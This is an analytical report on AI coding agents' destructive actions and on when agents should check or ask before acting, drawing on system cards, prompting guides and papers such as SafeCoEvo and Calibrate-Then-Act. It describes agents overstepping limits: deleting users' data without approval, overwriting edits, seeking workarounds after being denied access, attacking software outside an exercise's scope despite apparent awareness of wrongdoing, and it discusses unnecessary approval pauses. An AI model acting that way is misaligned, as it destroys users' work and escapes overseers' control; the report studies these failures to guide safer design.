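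OpenAI's immediate response concerned the software and settings around the model. Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* reports that Sottiaux promised to update the developer message (the standing instructions that Codex gives the model), steer more users towards safer permission settings, and add safeguards to the program that runs the model. Vaughan reports that a Codex update on 16 July recognized more forms of forced deletion and explained more clearly why it had blocked a command. Sottiaux's list did not include retraining Sol. OpenAI describes changes to training for GPT-6 Astra, including teaching the agent what common sense requires and penalizing unauthorized actions.

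### What the percentages count

The most widely repeated figures come from a simulation that OpenAI ran before release, in which Sol behaved destructively 0.019% of the time, compared with 0.003% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI took records of its own staff's coding sessions, removed the agent's final turn from each, and had both models produce a new one. Another model simulated the tools' responses, using a copy of the code from the time of the session. A monitoring model then graded each new turn for misbehaviour on a scale from 0 to 4.

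The rates in the card are for severity 3, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. Each percentage is the share of simulated final turns that the monitor flagged at this level. A turn can contain many commands, so the figures are not shares of commands or deletions. They are also not shares of users who lost data.

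OpenAI shows the rates in a chart and states in its text only that severity-3 actions became more frequent but remained rare. The figures of 0.019% and 0.003% (about one turn in 5,300 and one in 33,000) appear in Vaughan's post, credited to OpenAI. Vaughan also wrongly blames Sol for a deletion in April, two months before the model's release, so the two rates are best treated as rough estimates.

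Exact counts are available for a broader category of serious misbehaviour, which includes exposing private data and disabling monitoring as well as destructive actions. When OpenAI repeated the exercise in September with 54,218 tasks, the monitor flagged 73 of Sol's turns (0.135%) and 34 of Astra's (0.063%) at severity 3 or above. Destructive actions can account for only part of these totals.

The rates also depend on the tasks. thezvi reads the earlier chart as showing a rate of about 0.25% for circumventing restrictions alone, which is higher than Sol's total for all categories in September. Between the two measurements, OpenAI drew a different sample and increased its categories from six to eleven. OpenAI also suspects that Sol's persistence shows most at the highest reasoning settings, which its staff use heavily. Customers may see fewer incidents at lower reasoning settings and more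 if their prompts urge Sol never to give up.

### What such a rate would justify spending

Even a rough rate can be used as q, the chance of a wrong target, in the rule for when to check. Suppose a check stops nine in ten destructive actions and never raises a false alarm. The table shows the most this check could cost per turn and still be worthwhile. It uses the two rates that Vaughan reports and, as a generous upper figure, Sol's September total for all serious misbehaviour.

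| Loss from a mistake | GPT-5.5, q = 0.003% | Sol, q = 0.019% | Sol, q = 0.135% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $0.0001 | $0.0009 | $0.006 |
| $300 | $0.008 | $0.05 | $0.36 |
| $10,000 | $0.27 | $1.71 | $12.15 |
| $200,000 | $5.40 | $34.20 | $243 |

At the middle rate, spending two cents to check the environment on every turn is worthwhile if a mistake would cost more than about $117. Spending $2 to ask a question on every turn is worthwhile if a mistake would cost more than about $11,700. For GPT-5.5, those thresholds are about $740 and $74,000. A company that had set its checks to suit GPT-5.5 would have had reason to tighten them when it switched to Sol, even though Sol was the more capable model.

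However, checking every turn is wasteful if most turns involve no deletion. Suppose only one in 50 does, and all the destructive behaviour occurs in those turns. The chance of destructive behaviour in a turn with a deletion is then 0.95% instead of 0.019%. With $10,000 at stake, a check confined to such turns could cost up to $85.50 each time. The total budget is the same, but it is spent only on turns with deletions, which leaves enough per check to ask a person.

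OpenAI's destructive-actions evaluation suggests that when an agent finds changes it did not make, that is an even better time to stop and check whose they are. When a user's edits were in its way, Sol overwrote something in about 17% of attempts. Those tasks were deliberately difficult, so the figure would be too high for everyday work. Taken at face value, it would justify spending $15.30 to protect $100 worth of edits, whereas the average rate of 0.019% would justify less than two cents.

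### One user's risk and a million users' risk

Suppose a developer gives Sol 20 tasks a day on 250 days a year. At 0.019% per task, the developer should expect about one flagged destructive action a year. A million such developers would see about 3,800 flagged actions every working day, compared with 600 at GPT-5.5's rate.

Sottiaux's "handful of reports" is far below that. Many users keep the sandbox on, many flagged actions may destroy little of value, and some losses go unnoticed or unreported. The rate in OpenAI's own traffic may also not apply to other users. Suppose only one flagged action in 1,000 destroys something worth $10,000. A single developer would suffer such a loss about once in a thousand years, but a million developers would together suffer nearly four a day.

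Having more users does not by itself make more checking worthwhile. If a two-cent check on every task costs one user more than it saves, a million users together lose a million times as much. In this example, the expected loss is 0.19 cents per task, so the check would cost more than it saves at either scale. The agent's developer and its users may still choose differently, because they face different costs and know different things.

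A developer can build a safeguard once and give it to everyone. Suppose a rule against deleting a user's home folder costs $200,000 to write and test, takes no noticeable time to run, and would prevent all the losses in the example. It would save each user about $9.50 a year, so no single user would pay to have it built, but it would save a million users about $9.5 million a year. Deletions that become news also hurt the developer, and users don't count that harm in their own calculations.

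Users are unlikely to learn the rate from their own experience. After a year, 999 in 1,000 of the hypothetical developers would have seen no catastrophic loss and could reasonably conclude that full access was safe. OpenAI can compare models across tens of thousands of tasks and notice that a new one is worse before most customers have any trouble.

On the other hand, users know what they stand to lose. Someone running Codex on a disposable machine may be right to turn off every safeguard, while a freelancer with no backup could lose a livelihood, which matters more than its dollar value suggests. OpenAI can't reliably tell these customers apart, so a compulsory check would be excessive for the first and might be too little for the second. Safer defaults that users can change let people with unusual needs decide for themselves, but they work less well if people turn them off merely because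 they are annoying.

### When the agent already knows

The calculations so far assume that a check prevents harm by giving the agent information it lacked. That assumption fits the $HOME deletions but not every case, and Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5, a model launched in June 2026, gives a reason to doubt it more widely. The system card reports that while the model takes some destructive actions, its internal representations (patterns of network activity that researchers can match to concepts) show awareness that those actions are transgressive.

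Awareness here means that the model's computation contained information about the action being wrong, and the model acted anyway. It need not mean consciousness. This is stronger evidence than the PocketOS agent's confession because it concerns the model's state during the act. However, the computation might contain the information that a type of command is forbidden but not what this particular command will destroy, and a pattern that accompanies an action does not show what caused it.

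If the agent already knows that it shouldn't delete something, checking the target again doesn't help. Suppose a check identifies 90% of wrong targets, but in 40% of harmful deletions the agent would go ahead even though it knew it shouldn't. The check could then prevent at most 54% of harmful deletions, and a perfect check could prevent only 60%. Preventing the rest requires a barrier the agent can't ignore, such as a restricted token or a reviewer with the power to block the command.

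In OpenAI's tests, agents sometimes tried to get around barriers they had seen. In one set of office tasks, the agent met a warning or was denied access, and should have respected it. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol looked for another way to finish the task in 64% of attempts, and Astra in 19%. The stakes were mostly low, and the testers had turned off the models' usual safeguards.

Information about what is permitted can still help. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated network that seemed to offer internet access. OpenAI reports that Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly forbade it. In a sample of the runs most likely to go wrong, Astra's reasoning always considered the exercise's scope,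 but Astra still often went beyond it. Astra also frequently suspected that the environment was simulated, so its behaviour on a real network might differ.

A clear rule had a similar effect in OpenAI's workplace tests. When the testers gave Sol a written policy on when to obtain the user's approval, its rate of destructive actions fell from 2.9% to zero, and unauthorized transactions fell from 38% to 7.4%. The policy made it clearer what Sol was allowed to do, but contained no new information about the files or accounts Sol was handling.

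## Written instructions that set how cautious an agent should be

Companies that build agents on OpenAI's models have to write their own policies on when an agent should seek approval, and OpenAI publishes guides with sample text they can adapt. Its *GPT 5 prompting guide*, from August 2025, treats caution as a setting developers can adjust. OpenAI calls it "agentic eagerness", the balance between acting on initiative and waiting for guidance.

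### Two opposite settings

GPT-5 gathers a lot of context by default. In one sample prompt for reducing this, OpenAI tells the model to stop searching once it can name exactly what to change, or once about 70% of its top results point to the same place. A stricter version allows at most two tool calls, and the agent must report its findings to the user before making more. OpenAI recommends pairing such a limit with permission to proceed while unsure, for instance by accepting an answer that "might not be fully correct".

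The other prompt makes the agent more eager. Under this prompt, the agent should keep working until it has solved the problem, and should not hand the task back when it is uncertain. Instead of asking the user to confirm its assumptions, it should act on the most reasonable one and tell the user afterwards, because it can always adjust later.

The two settings are opposites, but each removes a kind of check. Under the two-call limit, an agent in PocketOS's situation could have looked up the volume or read the documentation before deleting anything, but not both, because the deletion itself uses one call. The persistence prompt lets an agent look things up as often as it likes, but would have discouraged it from asking Crane.

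OpenAI's *GPT-5 for coding cheatsheet* instructs coding agents not to ask the user, because "you can adjust later". That is a good reason not to ask about an edit the user can reverse, but a bad one for a permanent deletion. The cheatsheet includes no exception for deletions beside the instruction, though the full guide does.

### A threshold for each tool

OpenAI advises developers to vary an agent's tolerance for uncertainty by tool. A shopping agent should need much less uncertainty to stop and ask the user before using the payment tool than before using the search tool. Likewise, a coding agent should need much less uncertainty to ask before deleting a file than before searching text. The Decoder's *Prompting GPT-5 for agentic workflows and advanced coding applications* also reports this advice.

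The formula from the first section gives such a threshold. If questions raise no false alarms, an agent should ask when q·s·L > c, which rearranges to

q > c / (s·L).

The right side is the chance of error above which a question is worth asking. If the loss L is ten times as large, this threshold falls to a tenth. Suppose a question costs $2 of the user's time and catches nine in ten mistakes.

| Illustrative action | Loss if wrong | Ask when the chance of error is above |
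|---|---|---|
| Search the web | $0.05 | never |
| Delete a file that takes an hour to rewrite | $50 | 4.4% |
| Buy a ticket with no refund | $300 | 0.7% |

An agent with a 2% chance of error in all three cases should search, delete the file, and ask before buying the ticket. It should never ask about the search, because even a search that was certain to be wrong would waste less than the question. OpenAI's rule puts these actions in the right order without requiring the agent to calculate anything. But the guide gives no numbers for the thresholds, describing them only as lower or higher. Ding and colleagues tested a separate question, whether a model can weigh such losses unaided.

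### One delete tool for every target

The rule fails when the same tool handles targets of very different value. An agent may use the same delete tool for a $5 scratch file and a $200,000 database. In the earlier example, where each question cost $2, the threshold was about 44% for the file and one in 90,000 for the database.

A compromise threshold suits neither databases nor scratch files. Suppose one deletion in 100 affects such a database and the rest affect scratch files. The average loss from a mistake is then about $2,005, which gives a threshold of about one in 900. An agent with a one-in-10,000 chance of error would delete a database without asking, accepting an expected loss of $20 to avoid a $2 question. If it had a 1% chance of error about a scratch file, it would ask, spending $2 to prevent less than five cents of harm.

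The problem is worse for agents that use a command line. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Prompting Guide* (2025) introduces a shell tool that lets the model propose commands for the developer's system to run. Searching text and erasing a disk can both go through that tool, so a threshold set for the tool applies equally to both.

Any threshold also relies on the agent to notice its own doubt, so it doesn't protect against the confident errors that Song and Cai describe. An agent probably can't tell a one-in-90,000 chance of error from one in 1,000 either. For the most valuable targets, a low threshold therefore amounts to telling the agent to ask every time, and it would be clearer to write that.

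Still, a good argument for setting caution by tool is that an agent knows which tool it is about to use even when it is wrong about the target. If the PocketOS agent thought it was deleting only staging data, a rule based on the target's apparent value would have let it continue, but a strict rule for all volume deletions would still have applied. Software outside the model can also enforce a rule about tools, as Claude Code does with its tiers of review for different types of action.

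Developers can make a tool's type a better guide to how cautious the agent should be by splitting the tool in two. For example, they could provide one delete tool that works only in temporary folders and another for everything else. The agent could use the first freely, because it can't reach anything valuable, but would need approval to use the second. This works only if the first tool can't reach files outside the temporary folders. If it followed Windows junctions out of them, as the script that deleted 48,000 files did, the agent could delete files elsewhere without the approval it should need.

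### What OpenAI kept and what it changed

OpenAI's later guides still encouraged agents to act, at first even more strongly. The sample text for GPT-5.1 tells the agent to be "extremely biased for action" and to carry out a request even when the user's intent is somewhat ambiguous. If the user asks whether to make a change and the agent thinks the answer is yes, it should make the change.

The same guide has a more careful rule for a restaurant booking tool. If the customer's name or the time is missing, the agent must ask for it instead of guessing. A list of required facts is easier to follow than a rule based on how uncertain the agent is, but it works only if the developer can predict which facts will matter.

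OpenAI then began sorting actions by effect instead of by tool. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4* tells the agent to proceed when the user's intent is clear and the next step is reversible and low-risk. The agent should ask permission if the step is irreversible, affects something outside the session (by sending, purchasing, deleting or writing to production), or depends on sensitive information or a choice that the user hasn't supplied. When a fact is missing, the agent should look it up if it can and ask only if it can't.

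Sorting actions by effect partly solves the command-line problem, because a command that deletes something counts as a deletion whichever tool runs it. It also corrects the reasoning behind the GPT-5 prompt. OpenAI's newest guide, *Using GPT-6.2*, still encourages the agent to make assumptions and carry on, but it requires those assumptions to be reversible and the agent to stop before irreversible or destructive actions.

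OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* still limits searching, but it replaces a fixed number of calls with reasons to search again, such as a missing date or identifier. It says the agent should ask the user only when the missing information would materially change the answer or create meaningful risk, which is close to the value-of-information test. OpenAI also advises developers to use words like "always" and "never" only for rules with no exceptions, and to state a tool's side effects in that tool's description.

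The guides also have to correct for each model's habits. OpenAI (2025) reported in its guide to GPT-5.2 that the model took more tool actions than GPT-5.1. GPT-6 Astra is more likely than earlier models to ask for clarification, so OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* offers prompts that push it to act and a remedy for "unnecessary approval pauses". An instruction that corrects one model's habit can therefore push the next model too far the other way.

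One of the prompts for Astra goes too far in forbidding unrequested warnings and approval steps "due to hypothetical risk". A one-in-10,000 chance of deleting a $200,000 database is a hypothetical risk, but the expected loss is $20, which easily justifies asking a question that costs $2. Another sample prompt in the guide makes an exception for actions that are "clearly destructive or irreversible", but that would not help an agent that mistakes the database for a temporary folder.

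OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* has a similar weakness. Tech Dev Notes' *OpenAI Docs* (2026) dates the guide to 9 July, when users were starting to report Sol's deletions. The guide's sample policy requires confirmation for destructive actions, purchases, changes to outside systems and any large expansion of the task. The guide also recommends that developers name the local actions that are safe without asking, such as running tests. Lemos lost a production database to tests that Sol ran. The policy limits the agent to "non-destructive" validation, but the agent can't apply that rule until it finds out whether a test is destructive.

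OpenAI warns that repeating phrases such as "ask first" can make the model seek approval for safe, expected steps, which is a reason to keep the policy short. In a sample of its internal coding tests, shorter instructions raised scores by roughly 10–15% and cut costs by 33–67%. Those figures cover all kinds of instructions, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from removing warnings.

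Even the newer rules don't vary with the size of the loss, so deleting a scratch file falls under the same rule as deleting a customer database. In the earlier example of staged checking, an agent that followed the GPT-5.4 policy literally would ask about all 10,000 deletions, although only the 100 databases were worth asking about.

### SafeCoEvo's stricter instruction

An agent can also be required to investigate before every important action, whatever tool it uses. Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeCoEvo*, give their agent an instruction of this kind. Before it sends, deletes, deploys or changes anything of consequence, it must verify that:

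- the user has authorized this exact target;
- the request or the facts justify the exact parameters, meaning the details of the command;
- the object is already valid for the purpose, since deploying a broken program, for example, does not repair it.

If any of these fails, the agent should ask, make a recommendation without changing anything, or stop. For safety-critical tasks and those that affect outside systems, it should prefer a read-only check before making a change. When it works on critical infrastructure or on medical or financial systems, general authority doesn't allow it to choose the exact target and settings itself.

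The authorization check would have caught two of the earlier mistakes, the PocketOS deletion and Sol's removal of the wrong virtual machines. Both agents could have discovered that they lacked authorization by rereading the request. Rereading costs a fraction of a cent, so it is worthwhile even when little is at stake. The checks might not have caught the Windows deletion. The developer had asked for an updated mirror and the script started in the right folder, so an agent that never thought to look for links could have passed all three checks.

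The instruction tells the agent to do whatever it safely can first, and to ask only for information or permission it needs. Once an action passes the agent's own check, the agent can submit it to a guard, a separate small model that judges whether actions are safe. The agent should never submit an action it already knows is unauthorized.

Cheng and colleagues describe a failure that shows how the instruction differs from GPT-5's persistence prompt. A user reported power cuts in the northern part of a city. The agent listed the grids, found them labelled only as Sectors 1, 2 and 3, and noted that it couldn't tell which was northern. It sent a repair team to Sector 1 anyway and tried to restore power there. Under the persistence prompt, choosing the most likely sector would have been correct. SafeCoEvo recorded the lesson that admitting an ambiguity does not resolve it. The agent had presumably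 already received the stricter instruction, since SafeCoEvo draws its lessons from tasks it has supervised. If so, the agent ignored it.

### Effects on safety and task completion

SafeCoEvo keeps its model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, fixed and updates the written rules and the guard around it. After each task, another agent reads the record of the task and the benchmark's evaluation, then revises the rules for later tasks. After 512 tasks, the researchers retrain the guard, penalizing misses more heavily than false alarms.

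Over 1,024 tasks, the model alone had unsafe outcomes in 74.7% and completed 22.7%. With SafeCoEvo, it had unsafe outcomes in 14.0% and completed 76.1%. The strongest competing system, which also revises its rules from experience, had unsafe outcomes in 24.1% and completed 63.9%.

Most of the gain in completion came from 620 tasks in which an attacker tried to misdirect the agent. The other 404, from a general safety benchmark, are more like the accidents described so far. The researchers also held back 100 tasks from that benchmark to test the system on new cases.

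| | Unsafe, 404 tasks | Completed, 404 tasks | Unsafe, 100 new tasks | Completed, 100 new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 41.4% | 54.2% | 45% | 52% |
| Model and guard | 24.1% | 67.6% | 29% | 69% |
| SafeCoEvo with fixed rules and guard | 33.4% | 67.4% | 17% | 73% |
| Full SafeCoEvo | 26.9% | 69.2% | 23% | 68% |

Every version with safeguards was safer than the model alone and completed more tasks, which suggests that caution need not make an agent less useful. However, neither measure includes the extra steps, delays or questions that the safeguards required.

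The results don't show how much the instruction contributed. The closest comparison is between the guard alone and the version with fixed rules, which appears to include the instruction. Adding the rules raised unsafe outcomes by nine percentage points on the 404 tasks and lowered them by 12 on the 100 new ones. The two versions also differ in other rules and in how the agent uses the guard. On this evidence, the three-part check is sensible, but nobody has shown how many ordinary mistakes it prevents.

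The revised rules helped most against attacks. On 200 attacked tasks in unfamiliar settings, the version with fixed rules completed 2%, while full SafeCoEvo completed 88% with no unsafe outcomes. But the revised rules were no better than the fixed ones on the 100 new safety tasks. SafeCoEvo also learned them from a reliable verdict after every task, whereas a company whose agent deletes the wrong record may not find out for weeks.

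These benchmarks also contain far more danger than ordinary work does. If an agent makes mistakes in 41% of tasks, a $2 question that catches nine in ten of them is worthwhile whenever more than about $5 is at stake. At the mistake rate that Vaughan reports for Sol, that threshold rises to about $11,700. An instruction that improves both safety and completion in the benchmark could therefore cause over-checking in everyday use, unless the agent settles most of its doubts by quickly checking for itself instead of asking questions.

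## Calibrate-Then-Act: do agents adjust their checking to its cost?

Written instructions can ask an agent to check more when a mistake would do more harm, but the model still has to decide how much checking is worthwhile. In February 2026, Ding and colleagues tested whether a model can do this. They gave it three small tasks with a stated penalty for every check, and varied the penalty. Without help, the model mostly checked the same way whatever the penalty. It did better when its prompt included an estimate of how likely each possibility was.

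### A price on every check

In each task, the agent can't see some fact that determines whether it will succeed, such as the format of a data file. It can take exploring actions (checks), which reveal part of that fact, and it finishes with a committing action, such as giving an answer. A wrong answer scores zero. A correct answer scores one point, multiplied by a discount γ (between 0 and 1) for each check. If γ is 0.9, a correct answer after two checks scores 0.81.

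The discount differs from the fixed cost c in the first section's formula because it takes a share of whatever the task is worth. On a job worth $100, a discount of 0.9 makes the first check cost $10. For that check to cost two cents, the discount would have to be 0.9998.

Calibrate-Then-Act first uses a separate procedure to estimate the prior, the probability of each possible hidden state. The model then receives these probabilities and the discount in its prompt, and reasons about whether to check or commit. In a second version, Ding and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B, an open model that is small by current standards, with the estimates in its prompt.

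### Opening boxes by hand

The simplest task is a version of Pandora's box, a search problem that the economist Martin Weitzman analysed in 1979. One of several boxes contains a prize worth one point, and the agent knows how likely each box is to contain it. The agent can check whether a box contains the prize, or commit to a box, which ends the game.

Suppose the prize is in one of two boxes, and the likelier box has it with probability p. An agent that commits to that box immediately earns p on average. If it checks either box first, it learns where the prize is and is certain to earn the discounted reward γ. It should therefore check first when γ > p. If p is 0.7, a check is worthwhile when γ is 0.8 but not when γ is 0.6.

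The main text of the paper states a similar rule for any number of boxes: commit if the likeliest box has a probability above γ, and otherwise check it. With three boxes this can be wrong. The algorithm in the appendix gives the correct answer by working backwards from the last box. If q is the probability of the likeliest remaining box, the value of a set of boxes S is

V(S) = max{ q, γ·(q + (1 − q)·V(S without that box)) }.

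The first term is the value of committing now. The second is the value of checking, which finds the prize with probability q and otherwise leaves a smaller version of the same problem.

With priors of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 and a discount of 0.6, committing to the most likely box earns 0.50. If the agent checks that box first and finds it empty, the other two are equally likely, so checking again (0.6) is better than guessing (0.5). Checking first is therefore worth 0.6 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.48. The agent should commit, but under the main text's rule it would check, because 0.6 is greater than 0.5.

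The two options earn the same reward when γ² + γ = 1, which gives a discount γ of about 0.618. When the discount is between 0.5 and 0.618, an agent following the simple rule would check even though checking lowers its reward. Just above 0.5, it would earn about 0.375 instead of 0.50.

The rule is still right about when to commit, because checking can never yield a reward greater than γ. It goes wrong about when to check, because finding one box empty doesn't tell the agent where the prize is, so it may have to check again. An agent choosing among several similar databases has the same problem, since ruling one out may leave several more.

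The error in the main text doesn't affect the experiment, which compared the model's choices with those of the algorithm in the appendix. Ding and colleagues ran 100 games with three boxes and varied the priors and the discount.

| Qwen3-8B | Games matching the best policy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| No priors, reasoning off | 11% | 0.441 |
| No priors, reasoning on | 23% | 0.476 |
| Priors, reasoning off | 20% | 0.436 |
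| Priors, reasoning on | 94% | 0.625 |
| Best policy | 100% | 0.649 |

The rise from 23% to 94% is weaker evidence of the model's judgement than it may seem, because the best policy depends on the priors and no agent could reliably follow it without them. Comparing the two rows with priors is a fairer test of reasoning. In those rows, switching reasoning on raised the match from 20% to 94%.

In one game, the three boxes had probabilities of 4%, 68% and 28%, and each check cut the remaining reward by 80%. With reasoning off, the model checked the 4% box, then the 68% box, and then guessed the 28% box, when a correct guess was worth only 0.04. With reasoning on, it calculated an expected reward of 0.192 for checking the 68% box first and 0.68 for guessing it immediately, so it guessed.

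### Looking up an answer

Real agents rarely receive exact probabilities. In the second task, the model answered 1,000 questions about obscure facts and could look up a document before answering. Each lookup multiplied the reward by a discount factor that varied from 0.1 to 0.65, which reduced the reward by between 35% and 90%.

The agent should look up a document when its chance of being right afterwards, multiplied by the discount γ, is at least its chance of being right now. A model that always looked something up was right 57.8% of the time. At that accuracy, a lookup is worthwhile if the model's chance of being right without it is below about 35% when γ is 0.6, or below about 12% when γ is 0.2.

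The model's stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by about 62 percentage points on average. Ding and colleagues corrected the stated confidence using observed accuracy on a separate set of questions, which reduced the gap to about three points. They then put the corrected figure in the prompt.

| Policy | Questions looked up | Correct | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never look up | 0% | 22.6% | 0.226 |
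| Always look up | 100% | 57.8% | 0.213 |
| Model, reasoning off | 97.7% | 61.9% | 0.244 |
| Model, reasoning on | 61.4% | 50.1% | 0.283 |
| Model, reasoning on, with estimates | 65.3% | 51.2% | 0.293 |

Accuracy more than doubled when the model always checked rather than never checking, but its reward was slightly lower because the penalties for lookups were so large. With reasoning off, the model looked up nearly everything, whatever the penalty. With reasoning on, it looked up less, but the size of the penalty had only a weak effect. It tended to answer directly if it had a plausible candidate and to look things up otherwise.

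With the estimates, the model checked more often when lookups had a low cost and less often when they had a high cost. It looked up slightly more documents overall, so the improvement didn't come from checking less. The improvement was small, at 0.010 points or about 3.5%. Switching reasoning on had already gained four times as much.

### Testing a file before reading it

The third task is closer to an agent's everyday work. The agent must answer a question about a data file without knowing which character separates the columns, which quotation mark the file uses, or whether to skip the first row. It can test any of these features first or run code based on its best guess. The tests are perfectly reliable. If the code fails, the agent can try again, so a wrong guess is reversible and uses up one code run.

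The filename gives clues to the format. In one example, the estimated probabilities were 85% for the most likely separator, 59% for the most likely quotation mark and 61% for the most likely row setting. All three guesses are right together about 30% of the time. We can compare two simple plans, assuming a discount of 0.8 for each test. The agent could test all three features and then run the code, or run the code first and test only if it fails.

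| Illustrative figures | Test first | Run code first |
|---|---|---|
| A code run costs as much as half a test | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| A code run costs as much as four tests | 0.21 | 0.18 |

The better plan depends on the penalty for testing, even when the file and the agent's uncertainty stay the same. Without estimates, Qwen3-8B always tested something before running any code, whatever the task or penalty. Reinforcement learning reduced the number of tests, but the model still tested first, even though its training reward included the penalty.

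| Qwen3-8B | Tests per task | Code runs per task | Correct | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 2.67 | 1.42 | 95.8% | 0.229 |
| Prompt with estimates | 2.51 | 1.41 | 94.5% | 0.240 |
| Trained | 2.13 | 1.39 | 99.7% | 0.259 |
| Trained with estimates | 1.98 | 1.46 | 99.1% | 0.268 |

In one reasoning trace, the trained model inferred that a file with "tsv" (tab-separated values) in its name probably used tabs, but chose to test the separator "to be safe". Running code carried a high penalty in that task, so testing first was reasonable. However, the model never compared the penalties for testing and running code, and it would presumably have tested even if the penalty for running code had been small.

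The estimates gave the trained model a statistically clear advantage only when a code run cost no more than a test. At the two higher code-run costs, testing first was usually sensible, and the habit of doing so did little harm.

Fixed plans also did well when they suited the cost of checking. Running code first with the most likely format matched the model trained with estimates at three of the four cost levels, and always testing first matched it at the fourth. A developer who knows what checks will cost could therefore write a fixed rule and lose little. Adjusting to the cost is more useful when the cost changes from one task to the next.

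Poor estimates can leave the agent with a lower reward than no estimates. The estimates came from a tiny model that read the filename and identified 67% of the features correctly. When Ding and colleagues deliberately damaged its predictions, the reward fell gradually, and they conclude that even noisy estimates help. But the agent earned 0.259 with no estimates and only 0.251 with either the noisy estimates or equal odds for every option. When the estimates were confidently wrong, the reward fell to 0.203.

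### What changes when a mistake is severe

A wrong answer in these tasks merely earns nothing, so it can never cost more than the point the agent hoped to win. Deleting the wrong database is different. The two-box game shows how much this matters. Suppose picking the wrong box also loses L points. Committing is then worth p − (1 − p)·L, while a perfect check still earns γ, so the agent should check when

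γ > p − (1 − p)·L.

If the likelier box has a 99% chance, the rule changes as follows.

| Loss from the wrong box | Check when γ is above | Most a check can be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 1% of the prize |
| 10 prizes | 0.89 | 11% of the prize |
| 50 prizes | 0.49 | 51% of the prize |
| 99 prizes | 0 | the whole prize |

In the original game, an agent that is 99% sure should refuse almost any check. But if a mistake would destroy 99 times what success would gain, the same agent should accept any check that leaves some of the prize. Deleting the first section's $200,000 database would save $5, so L is 40,000 times the prize. Even with a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the agent should accept a perfect check at any price below $5.

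Training on the original rewards would teach an agent to skip checks that this calculation requires. Adding severe losses to the training would help only if the agent encountered them often enough to learn from them. The file-reading test has 300 tasks at four levels of checking cost, which makes 1,200 runs. If a disaster occurred once in 10,000 runs, there would be an 89% chance that none occurred during the test.

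The penalty for checking is also far larger than for most real checks. Even the smallest penalty for a lookup was 35% of the reward, whereas reading a database's name might cost a fraction of a cent. The result is therefore more relevant to running long tests or asking a person a question than to quick lookups. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks are simpler than real deployments, with fewer possible actions and less noise.

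### Larger models and the price of looking

Larger models check less often when checking carries a penalty. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) gave four models the chance to inspect safety evidence before acting. All four inspected it every time when there was no penalty. With a 60-point penalty for inspecting, the rate fell to 72% for Claude Opus 4.8, 33% for GPT-5.5, 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 18% for o3. The paper used scenarios where models had previously inspected little, so these rates do not describe their behaviour in general.

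A model can react to a price without weighing it correctly, because the right response also depends on how serious a mistake would be. Prompt wording also affected how often models inspected at the same price. When the prompt described an obligation, GPT-5.5's inspection rate rose from 33% to about 50%, and Opus 4.8's rose from 72% to over 90%. The wording may have made inspection seem like part of the procedure. If so, developers may be able to restore checks that a high price would otherwise discourage by wording prompts this way.

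Recent agents also have strong checking habits when nobody specifies a penalty for checking. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026), ten command-line agents checked their finished work in 99.5% of cases. When a check found no error, the work was correct only about half the time. When a check correctly found an error, the agents repaired it in 49% of cases. These agents would gain much more from better checks than from more frequent ones.

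More reasoning doesn't reliably improve the choice of checks. *Sophrosyne* (2026) found that database agents inspected up to 65% more tables than their queries needed, and that raising the reasoning effort made almost no difference. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) reports that higher effort led agents to check their own work more without reliably improving the result. In one task, the model GLM-5.2 passed at lower effort when asked to clean up a code repository. At maximum effort it checked more, but it also rewrote the project's history and removed a commit (a saved version of the code) that it was supposed to preserve.

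*Termination Lag* (2026) measured how long coding agents keep working after solving a problem. In the main tests, a median of 35–60% of the steps in a successful run came after the first correct fix. The agents spent most of these steps checking and exploring, and some of their later edits broke the fix.

That figure overstates the waste, because an agent doesn't know that its first fix is correct. If it is 70% sure, a test may be well worth running even when it only confirms the fix. *JET* (2026) similarly counts every tool call as unnecessary once the agent has the information for its best answer. Both measures rely on hindsight that the agent doesn't have when it decides whether to check.

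The timing of checks can matter more than their number. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) tested a system that compares a coding agent's possible next actions before the agent takes one. The agent solved 76.6% of problems when the system checked only near the end of the task, covering 4% of the steps. It solved 75.0% when the system checked every fifth step, covering 21%. The difference is small, but checking more often did not improve the solve rate.

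### Finishing a task without knowing the environment

The evidence so far suggests that agents check too much, or at the wrong moments. In *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (January 2026), Liu, Yuan and colleagues used a test called Task2Quiz and concluded the opposite, that agents explore too little. They had agents complete tasks in text-based games, then quizzed them about the same surroundings. The test has 30 environments, 224 tasks and 1,967 questions, which cover where things are, how rooms connect, which key fits which lock, and properties such as whether a box is locked.

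| Model, keeping its full history | Tasks completed | Quiz answers correct | Correct on hidden properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 68.8% | 50.2% | 35.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 63.8% | 54.3% | 27.6% |
| GLM-4.6 | 61.2% | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 34.4% | 58.6% | 43.7% |

GPT-5.1 completed twice as many tasks as Qwen3-32B but scored lower on the quiz, so finishing a task is weak evidence that an agent understands its environment. This matters for the accidents described earlier, because an agent can finish hundreds of jobs in a system without learning which volumes hold live data.

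All four models did worst on hidden properties, which an agent can discover only by acting. For example, an agent has to try to open a box to learn that it is locked. Liu, Yuan and colleagues conclude that agents explore too little because their training rewards them for finishing tasks in few steps.

The quiz is weaker evidence for this explanation than its creators suggest. To avoid penalizing an agent for facts it had no chance to observe, they mark questions about rooms it never visited as unanswerable, and the correct response appears to be that it can't know. A low score may therefore reflect poor memory or reasoning about what the agent did see. The scoring could also explain Qwen3-32B's high score, if completing fewer tasks left it with more questions it could correctly decline.

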